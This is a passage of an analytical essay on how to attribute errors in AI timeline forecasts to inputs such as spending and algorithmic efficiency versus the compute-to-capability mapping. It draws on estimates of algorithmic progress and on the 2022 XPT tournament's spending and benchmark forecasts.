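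Combining A's mapping with B's spending forecast has risks. One outcome is little evidence, and A's 5 percent for the low-spending case remains untested because spending was high. The two parts of a forecast may also depend on each other. If B expected high spending because he thought labs would need enormous amounts of compute, then the same belief made him underestimate the capability. Someone who trusts A's mapping should then be less sure of B's 60 percent for high spending.

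### When only the headline survives

Now suppose forecaster C published 12.5 percent and nothing else. She scores −2.08, like the others. Afterwards she can say that she had the model right but never expected so much money, like A. She can also say that she had always expected the spending boom, like B. Both explanations fit her published number, so nobody can show that either is false. She may not know which is true herself, since people who know the outcome easily remember their reasoning as better than it was.

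A and B published the parts of their forecasts, committing to three numbers instead of one, so they can't make up a story about why they missed. This answers a strict judge's objection that only headlines should count because forecasters can make up such stories.

Besides losing the excuse, C's readers can't re-run her forecast as evidence about spending comes in. If spending has clearly taken off by 2028, A's published numbers imply an 80 percent chance of the capability and B's imply 20 percent, and readers can ask which is more plausible while there is still time to act. C's 12.5 percent goes out of date, and nobody can reuse half of her forecast, as with the 50 percent forecast above.

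Publishing only the mapping is no better. *Forecasting with regression* notes that the error ranges around a scenario forecast leave out uncertainty about the inputs, because a scenario takes its inputs as given. A forecaster who said only "80 percent if spending is high" would earn an excellent score in this example without telling anyone whether to expect the capability. The joint score needs both the chance that the condition holds and the chance of the capability if it does.

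### Sharing out a shortfall in growth

Models like the toy forecast give growth rates instead of probabilities, but logarithms can also divide their errors among the inputs. The yearly growth factors of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency multiply to give the growth factor of effective compute, so their logarithms add, and so do the logarithms of their errors. If a forecaster underestimates growth, each input's share of the shortfall is the logarithm of its own error divided by the logarithm of the total error.

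Suppose spending grows 3.2-fold a year instead of doubling as in the toy forecast, algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold instead of 1.25-fold, and FLOP per dollar grows as forecast.

| Input | Forecast yearly growth | True yearly growth | log₁₀(true ÷ forecast) | Share of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2 | 3.2 | 0.204 | 40% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.301 | 60% |
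| Effective compute | 3.1 | 10 | 0.505 | 100% |

These shares are the same whichever input comes first. By the same calculation, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in the biological anchors model, on the growth rates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

A miss measured in years can't be divided this way, because the shares depend on which input is corrected first. The forecast wait was 12.1 years and the true wait is 6, a miss of 6.1 years. Correcting spending first reduces the wait to 8.6 years, so spending accounts for 3.5 years of the miss and algorithms for the other 2.6. Correcting algorithms first reduces the wait to 7.5 years, so algorithms account for 4.6 years and spending for 1.5. Spending's share of the miss is 58 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. The order matters because the wait is the distance divided by the growth rate, so the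 faster effective compute is already growing, the fewer years a further increase can save. Averaging the two orders gives spending 2.5 years and algorithms 3.6, which is a reasonable compromise but still a convention.

Measuring the error in orders of magnitude, unlike measuring it in years, can also separate the inputs from the threshold. In the toy case where both were wrong in the same direction, actual growth was tenfold and the actual threshold was 10²⁹, so the capability arrived in 2033. The forecaster expected about 10²⁷·⁵ effective FLOP that year and thought the capability needed 10³², a gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude. The largest training run that year used 10²⁹. The forecast inputs were therefore 1.5 orders too low and the threshold 3 orders too high, so the inputs explain a third of the gap and the mapping two-thirds.

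If the errors run in opposite directions, one of the numbers is negative. The lucky forecaster, who got 2042 right with growth too slow and a threshold a millionfold too low, would have errors of about six orders of magnitude in each direction. They sum to zero, but both remain visible when listed separately. However, an analyst can't calculate the threshold error until the capability arrives.

The arithmetic gives the exact size of each error but doesn't show what caused it. If the compute that labs use for experiments sets the pace of algorithmic progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed, a forecaster who underestimated spending would also have underestimated algorithmic progress, and some of the 60 percent that the table attributes to algorithms would come from the mistake about spending. Probabilities handle this better because a forecaster can say how fast algorithms will improve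 if spending doubles each year and how fast if it triples, and readers can score the algorithm forecast given the spending that occurred.

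## The case that inputs and model cannot be fully separated

To score the parts of a forecast separately, an analyst needs a true value for every input. The price of gas is on record, but researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from performance.

People who doubt that inputs and model can be separated also argue that spending on AI depends partly on how capable AI has become, so a mistake in forecasting capability can look like a mistake in forecasting spending. They also argue that when a prediction fails, we know that some assumption behind it was wrong but not which one.

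### What compute doesn't explain

Analysts usually measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much extra training compute alone should have improved AI systems, then crediting the rest of the improvement to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the Solow residual, economists' estimate of productivity growth, which is the output growth left over after counting additional workers and machines.

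Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models, because models of one generation differ in compute but share algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

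But k belongs to the mapping, since it relates compute to capability. Using Llama 2's k, the compute needed falls fourfold a year, and using Llama 3.1's, it falls twentyfold. A low k means that compute adds little capability, so algorithms must account for more of the same improvement. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different, and gave a range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

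Accurate measurements of efficiency on different tasks can also lead to opposite conclusions about a forecaster's threshold. Suppose that between 2030 and 2032 researchers cut the compute needed to pass an easy test from 10²¹ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²⁰, and the compute needed to pass a hard test from 10²⁴ to 10²². Efficiency doubled every year on the easy test and rose tenfold every year on the hard one. In the toy forecast, the threshold was six orders of magnitude away in 2030 and physical compute grew 2.5-fold a year. Suppose also that the capability arrived in 2036. With the rate from the easy test, the re-run gives mid-2038, and the threshold looks about 64 times too high. With the rate from the hard test, it gives early 2034, and the threshold looks about 240 times too low.

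According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Small choices within one task also change the result. Hernandez and Brown found that researchers in 2019 could match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also thought their method missed the largest gains, because they could start measuring only after some system had reached the chosen level. They guessed that the advances that first make a capability possible might be worth a hundredfold or more. Transformative AI would be a new capability of this kind.

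### How far the estimates differ

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on predicting text. They took a standard formula for how a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow, and let each unit of size and data count for more every year. In their best fit, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the further training that makes it useful.

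The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper estimates how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some system has reached it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any model before them.

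| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold (1.8 to 5) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

In the full version of MIRI's post, the compute needed for a score of 45 falls about 30,000-fold a year, while the compute needed for a score of 50 falls only twofold. The author says that nobody should be confident in a particular number from this method, and expects a drop of about twentyfold over the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

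Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how such lines can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls 244 million-fold a year.

A catch-up rate is also the wrong measure for most forecasts. Developers trying to match an existing system can save a lot of compute by training a smaller model on its outputs. They can't do this for a capability that no system has yet, so a forecaster who used MIRI's rate to predict when the first transformative AI will arrive would expect it too early.

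The Epoch AI post, whose writer worked on some of the published estimates, reports that their error ranges ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He guesses tenfold, allows anything from twofold to fiftyfold, and admits that he might guess differently on another day. He still trusts that progress is "several times per year", partly because several methods point that way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues against relying on a similar agreement among three published figures, which have halving times of six to eight months. It argues that two of them concern the cost of training and are misleading for different reasons, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

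Despite the disagreement, all the central estimates in the table are higher than the 1.3- or 1.4-fold that Cotra assumed. Her error was therefore almost certainly in the direction Alexander describes, but its size is much less certain.

### Algorithms that improve with scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training two kinds of language model at a range of small sizes: the transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in today's systems, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

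Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 2023 compute budgets and estimated that the transformer's advantage would have grown to 352-fold. In total, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data, both of which provide larger gains at larger scale. Everything else they counted came to about 2.6-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same figure for the scale-independent part and converts it to roughly 9 percent a year, which is slower than Cotra assumed.

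If this is right, part of what analysts call algorithmic progress results from spending. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, citing the same research, reports that between 2017 and 2025 algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient for developers whose compute grew at the historical rate, but only 155 times more efficient for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. So even if experiments had no effect on the pace of research, spending could account for part of the 60 percent assigned to algorithms in the toy table of growth rates.

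The measured rate also depends on what analysts compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that use a newer technique, mixture of experts, which roughly halves the compute needed. The series improves by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with size. But it stays about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against them the yearly rate of progress is zero.

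The evidence for these large effects is thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the results by several orders of magnitude. The total also depends heavily on the exact slopes, and Forethought's much larger figure shows how much it can vary. Epoch AI adds that AI systems have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and gains from scale can't explain that improvement. But Ho and colleagues assumed in 2025 that algorithms help equally at every scale because they had too little data to check.

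Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes another way to confuse compute with algorithmic progress. Labs choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. The usual method overstates progress if the labs with better algorithms in a given year use less compute, and understates it if they use more. In his simulations, estimates were off by as much as a factor of four in either direction. He also found weak evidence that Epoch's estimate overstates progress by a factor of nine.

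The residual left after accounting for compute is usually called "algorithmic progress". Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this name is misleading because most of the residual comes from better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports his claim with an experiment that compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2, a recent open model, with improvements in public training data since 2019. Data had contributed more. So a forecaster who reports being surprised by algorithms may have been surprised by data instead, which many forecasts list as a separate input or leave out.

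### Money follows capability

Analysts can count dollars without testing any AI system, but a forecast of spending can still depend on a forecast of what AI systems will be able to earn. Suppose two forecasters agree that a lab's next training run will cost half of what its current system earns. The first expects the current system to earn $200 million and the second expects $2 billion, so they forecast next runs of $100 million and $1 billion. If the run costs $1 billion, the first forecaster's input was wrong by a factor of ten, even though she was right about how revenue affects investment. She underestimated how much a system trained with the current amount of compute would earn.

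Beliefs about how much compute transformative AI needs could also affect spending forecasts. People who think it needs an enormous amount will expect fewer useful systems along the way, less revenue and less investment. If they came to believe in a lower threshold, they would probably raise their spending forecasts too. This may partly explain why participants in a large 2022 forecasting tournament expected so little spending on training runs.

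There is some historical evidence that investment follows results. Hernandez and Brown say that AlexNet set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Private investment in AI start-ups then rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think this growth was probably important for sustaining algorithmic progress. On that account, a new capability attracted money, which paid for better algorithms, which produced further capabilities. A forecaster who underrated AlexNet's importance in 2012 could easily have underestimated the investment, algorithmic progress and capabilities that followed.

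Some models include this feedback. GATE, the model by Erdil and colleagues, calculates investment by comparing the cost of more chips and research with the gains from automating more of the economy. Lowering the compute that automation requires therefore changes how much investment is worthwhile. In a simpler model, where the forecaster enters a spending path directly, she can combine a low compute requirement with investment that doesn't respond to it.

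This creates a problem for re-runs. Suppose an analyst gives even odds to thresholds of 10²⁹ and 10³² effective FLOP. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a spending boom if the threshold is low, because useful systems would appear early, and a 15 percent chance if it is high. If spending then booms, she should be 80 percent sure that the threshold is low. A re-run that raises the spending but keeps even odds on the threshold would give a later date than her beliefs imply.

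Spending can still be measured despite this feedback. If the largest run cost $1 billion, the forecast of $100 million was wrong whatever the reason. Investors also make mistakes, so spending can boom on hopes that the technology never fulfils. The analyst in the example should be less sure of the low threshold if she thinks investors are following one another. To tell whether a bad spending forecast came from a bad view of AI, critics would need to know how much the forecaster expected labs to spend at each level of capability, and few forecasters publish that.

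### No assumption is tested alone

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction, a scientist also needs assumptions about instruments and background conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine went further, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. Similarly, an AI forecaster whose date is wrong can always keep the threshold by changing one of the inputs.

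Ho and colleagues (2024) had a mild form of this problem. They tried about 90 versions of their formula and chose one in which better algorithms make each unit of compute count for more at a steady rate. Other versions, which let algorithms change how steeply performance rises with scale, did almost as well at predicting the results of models left out of the fit. They explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation, against 91 percent for the chosen version. The data therefore gave little basis for choosing between two accounts that would divide the error in a missed forecast differently between inputs and model.

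Scientists are sometimes right to rescue a theory by changing a side assumption. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and blamed an input, proposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. When Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, Le Verrier again blamed an input, proposing an unseen planet closer to the Sun. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity, which showed that this time the fault was in the model.

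The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test in 1970 that separates the two cases. Changing a side assumption is legitimate if the change predicts something new, beyond the failure it was meant to explain, and observers confirm at least some of it. In 1990 the psychologist Paul Meehl added that a theory is worth rescuing this way only if it has already made risky predictions that came true, and their success would have been a strange coincidence if the theory were badly wrong.

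A forecaster who blames algorithms can meet Lakatos's condition. If algorithms in general improved faster than she assumed, the compute needed for other tasks should also have fallen quickly. Text-prediction data from 2012 to 2023 show such a fall, and nobody collected them to defend a forecast of transformative AI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the same training compute, which implies that algorithms improved two- to fivefold a year. Either result could have contradicted her explanation.

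So the measurement of algorithmic progress is less circular than it seems, because analysts measure the rate on tasks that existing models can do and apply it to a capability that no model has. It would be fully circular only if they derived the rate from the date of that capability and then used it to explain the date. The assumption that progress on existing tasks carries over to the new capability is still untested, and it is part of the mapping.

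Meehl's condition is harder to meet. Cotra's model has earned some credit, by Alexander's account, but mainly for the general idea that compute drives progress. Her thresholds have not yet been put to a risky test.

### Inputs that analysts can observe

Money, chips and hours of training can be measured without judging how good the resulting system is. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training compute grows about fivefold a year for the models that use the most. A critic can therefore say that a forecast of these inputs was wrong without taking a view of the mapping.

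Labs often keep their compute figures secret, so analysts have to estimate them, sometimes badly. If a lab published its records, they would show how much compute a training run used, but the rate of algorithmic progress would still depend on the choice of task, scale and comparison. For algorithms and data quality, the line between input and mapping is partly a convention, so the claim that "algorithms caused the miss" needs to come with the convention used.

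| Input | How analysts measure it | Independent of capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Accounts, chip purchases, rental prices | Yes, though capability influences how much labs spend |
| FLOP per dollar | Chip specifications and prices | Yes |
| Length of training | Dates and hours that labs report | Yes, when labs disclose it |
| Physical compute | Number of chips × speed × time | Yes, but often an outside estimate |
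| Amount of data | Count of words or tokens | Yes |
| Quality of data | How much better models perform after training on it | No |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Compute saved at a fixed level of performance | No |

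## Which forecasts got spending and data wrong

The most common excuse for a missed AI forecast is that the inputs grew faster than anyone assumed. Analysts can check this for spending and the quantity of data, which they can measure directly. In a large forecasting tournament held in 2022, spending did grow faster than the forecasters assumed, but this explains less of their scepticism about AI than one might expect.

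### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general.

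Rose Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* describes how the XPT forecasting tournament worked. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments. For questions that nobody can settle for decades, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument did not materially change the views of either the experts or the superforecasters on the largest risks.

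Three of the questions were about inputs to AI: spending on the largest training run, the price of computation, and the efficiency of training on image recognition. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and between 14 and 21 experts answered each one. No more than six of the experts specialised in AI, and most of the others studied catastrophic risks.

### A $35 million training run

The spending question asked how much the largest AI experiment would cost in compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. The discussion under Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives a 2030 median of about $100 million and a 95th percentile of $250 million. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling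 every 8.4 years, which puts the 2050 median at about $300 million.

That is growth of about 9 percent a year. Hadshar gets 6 to 11 percent for superforecasters and 6 to 20 percent for experts when using the low and high ends of the forecasts instead of the medians. These rates are averages over 26 years, and the forecasts implied faster growth in the near term. Going from $35 million to $100 million in six years requires growth of 19 percent a year, so the superforecasters apparently expected moderate growth until 2030 and about 6 percent a year after that.

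Epoch AI put the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about $50 million, so the superforecasters' figure of $35 million for the end of 2024 was already too low in 2022. The size of the error depends on the accounting. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024) estimated that GPT-4 cost about $40 million, counting only energy and the share of the chips' working life that the run used up, or about $78 million at cloud rental prices. Google's Gemini Ultra, from late 2023, would have cost about $191 million at rental prices. The superforecasters' figure is below all of these estimates. The experts' $60 million is between Cottier and colleagues' two estimates for GPT-4, so it was not bad for 2022, but it was much too low for 2024 at rental prices.

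The forecasts of growth were much worse. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI later estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost about $490 million. That is nearly twice the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 and more than their median for 2050.

No official answer has been published to compare with these estimates. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives no result for training costs. The question counted secret experiments as well as published ones, and a panel of experts would decide the answer if no authoritative figure existed. Counting secret runs can only raise the maximum cost, so an official answer would probably make the forecasts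 look worse.

### Why they expected so little

Some of the teams' written reasons were sensible given what they knew. One team thought training costs had stayed at about $10 million for years, because AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program of 2017, and PaLM, Google's language model of 2022, had cost roughly the same. Another calculated that, if the trend of the 2010s had continued, the largest training run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. To anyone who believed costs had been flat, $35 million was a sizeable increase.

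Several teams thought money was about to become scarcer, pointing to cost-cutting at Meta and Google and the end of "easy money". One noted a suggestion that the recent spending had just been researchers showing off. That summer, the market downturn also made Cotra think a $1 billion training run by 2025 was a little less likely than she had thought in 2020.

Other teams expected a shortage of data. Earlier in 2022 DeepMind had published its Chinchilla study, which found that developers were training models on too little text for their size. One team inferred that there would not be enough data to train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, and that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla".

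Some forecasters also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to lower the cost of a training run. Chips did get cheaper and algorithms did improve, but the labs used the savings to train larger systems and increased their budgets as well. These forecasters were wrong about how one input affects another. Scoring their forecasts of chips, algorithms and spending separately would show that the spending forecast was too low, but not that a mistaken belief about how the other two affect spending had helped cause the error.

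A few participants argued, correctly as it turned out, that rich companies were competing hard and would spend more as AI began to earn money, but their argument did not prevail. The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount.

The forecasters also had less information than their critics do now. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out that when the tournament closed in October 2022, nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had cost. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed.

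The forecast of chip prices failed partly because forecasters used outdated data. The superforecasters' median for 2024 works out to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, while Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times as much. Part of the gap arises because the question asked about retail prices, which are two or three times what large companies pay. But one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question referred to, and so predicted fewer FLOP per dollar for 2024 than those chips already delivered.

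The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, but both forecast progress that was too slow. Epoch AI estimated from historical data that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every nine months. The superforecasters' medians imply a halving every 1.6 years for matching AlexNet, while Cotra assumed two to three and a half years for transformative AI. Comparing the two forecasts is only roughly valid, because she had deliberately slowed the benchmark rate. One team calculated that the pace Hernandez and Brown had measured up to 2019 would give a 382-fold efficiency gain by 2024 and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030. Others expected a slowdown, partly because OpenAI had invited researchers to submit new efficiency records and nobody had. Both forecasts used wrong inputs, but the XPT's largest error was in spending and Cotra's was in algorithms.

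### Their inputs in other people's models

The XPT did not ask anyone for a threshold, so its forecasts do not make a complete model. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore put the XPT's inputs into two existing models, Cotra's and Epoch AI's Direct Approach. The Direct Approach, released in May 2023, works similarly to Cotra's model but takes its threshold from scaling laws, the measured relation between training compute and a model's errors, instead of from brains and evolution.

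| Model | Source of the inputs | Median date | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra, 2020 | About 2050 | 46% | 78% |
| Biological anchors | XPT superforecasters | About 2090 | 20% | 60% |
| Direct Approach | Epoch AI's defaults | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
| Direct Approach | XPT superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 66% |
| Direct Approach | XPT experts | 2052 | 49% | 74% |

Replacing a few growth rates moves the date by 16 to 40 years. (In her post on AI timelines, Hadshar gives about 2080 for the second row, but the probabilities she reports, 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100, fit 2090 better.) Spending growth made the most difference in both models. Over 25 years, spending grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every 2.5 years, but about eightfold if it doubles every 8.4 years.

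The last row shows that the starting level mattered less than the growth rate. The experts' $60 million matched Epoch AI's figure for current spending, so their inputs differed from the defaults only in growth. Based on the historical trend, Epoch AI projected that spending would rise by 34 to 91 percent a year, while the experts expected 6 to 20 percent. The experts also expected slower algorithmic progress. Those two differences delayed the median by 16 years.

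Epoch AI's ranges are 80 percent intervals, while the XPT's run from the group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th. But the superforecasters' range for spending growth is so far from Epoch AI's that this difference in definition hardly matters.

The forecasters' own probabilities are much lower than those the models give with the forecasters' inputs, which suggests that inputs were not their main disagreement with the modellers. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, and Cotra's model gives about 35 percent. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' own median was 3.75 percent. The experts' median was 16 percent, compared with 65 percent from the Direct Approach with their inputs.

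Replacing Epoch AI's default inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the Direct Approach's 2070 probability from 76 to 53 percent. The superforecasters' own probability is 3.75 percent, another 49 points lower. By this rough measure, the inputs account for about a third of the gap.

Some of the remaining two-thirds comes from differing definitions. The survey defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 percent. The Direct Approach estimates when AI will reach human-level performance on a transformative task, and Cotra's model estimates when somebody will be able to afford the necessary compute. A forecaster could expect either by 2070 and still doubt that the world economy would grow so fast. But the survey also asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has comparable effects,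 and the superforecasters' median for that was 13 percent by 2070. Even when the gap is measured from this figure, the inputs explain only 37 percent of it.

The survey answers are also shaky, so the decimals in a figure like 3.75 percent mean little. The superforecasters gave a 3.75 percent chance of 15 percent growth by 2070 and a 3 percent chance of it by 2100, but the chance by the later date cannot be lower. About 26 percent of them gave general AI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38 percent agreed that it would arrive within fifty years. In the tournament, the same group gave a 20.5 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that general AI exists.

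Still, rounding can't plausibly turn it into 53. The superforecasters evidently doubted the mapping as well. Their teams argued that scaling laws might not hold, that the last part of the problem might be the hardest, and that earlier forecasters of advanced AI had a poor record. Others expected wars, recessions or deliberate slowdowns, which neither model includes. So errors about spending can explain only part of the superforecasters' scepticism.

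The substitution also works only for someone who accepts the models' thresholds. A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* preferred a lower range of thresholds and, keeping Cotra's other inputs, got a median of about 2030. When the threshold is close, growth in later decades has little effect on the forecast.

### Four benchmark surprises

Tournament participants also forecast AI scores on three tests. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. Participants also forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

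| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the superforecasters predicted that machines would capture about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. The more accurate and less accurate participants held similar views about long-term risk.

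The spending forecast may explain some of the benchmark misses, since people who expect a $35 million training run will probably expect weaker systems. But the tournament asked about spending and scores separately, and did not ask what score to expect if a run cost $500 million. A superforecaster who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3 percent chance may have misjudged the spending or what it would buy, and the forecast alone doesn't show which. The same is true of forecaster C, who published only a headline.

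Someone with the individual forecasts could check whether participants who expected more spending also expected higher scores. A correlation would suggest that they believed the two were linked, but it would not show how strong they thought the link was.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores. The results a year later were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, according to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). In the summer of 2022, XPT teams were writing that training costs had not risen for years. If the teams were right, more expensive training runs cannot have caused the surprise, and Steinhardt's forecasters must have underestimated either progress in algorithms and data or what a given amount of compute could do. But the teams may have been wrong, since costs are often secret and PaLM was a far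 larger run than GPT-3.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were among the best calibrated.

### A trend too expensive to last

The XPT teams were not the first to think the money would run out. In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis showing that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Chip prices were falling far more slowly, so the cost of those runs had to rise steeply.

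In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a 2018 note for the research group AI Impacts, Ryan Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much companies or governments were willing to pay. One XPT team cited an AI Impacts note for a cost of $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. Carey's rate reproduces that figure, since an increase from $10 million to $200 billion is 4.3 orders of magnitude and would take about five to six years.

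Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology extended the same trend in *AI and Compute*. They calculated that a single training run would cost as much as US GDP by about 2026. They also expected difficulty supplying and connecting enough chips, and concluded that the field could not rely on compute alone for another decade.

These conditional forecasts were right. The trend had to slow because continuing it would have become unaffordable, and it did slow. Hadshar cites a later analysis with more data that put the doubling time at about six months, which is fourfold growth a year instead of tenfold. The largest runs of 2024 and 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, several hundred times less than $200 billion.

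But proving that spending cannot follow one path gives little information about which path it will follow. The old trend's $200 billion is almost 6,000 times the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024, and the affordability argument is compatible with nearly every figure in between. The XPT team that cited the argument used it as a reason to forecast spending near its existing level. Carey's upper limit of ten years, by contrast, allowed growth to continue until 2028.

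### Three kinds of spending

"AI spending" can mean the cost of one training run, a company's total spending on computation, or the industry's investment in data centres. A forecast may be right about one and wrong about another. Industry investment is the largest of the three and the least relevant to the XPT.

The XPT's spending question covered a single experiment, as does Epoch AI's $490 million figure for Grok 4. That figure doesn't include the many smaller experiments a lab runs first or the cost of answering users' questions.

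A company's total compute spending covers more than the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Final training runs for released models made up only a minority of that $5 billion. One XPT team had suggested that AI systems might become modular, so that total training spending would rise substantially while each experiment stayed small. The experiments did not stay small, but the team was right that the largest run is a poor guide to total spending.

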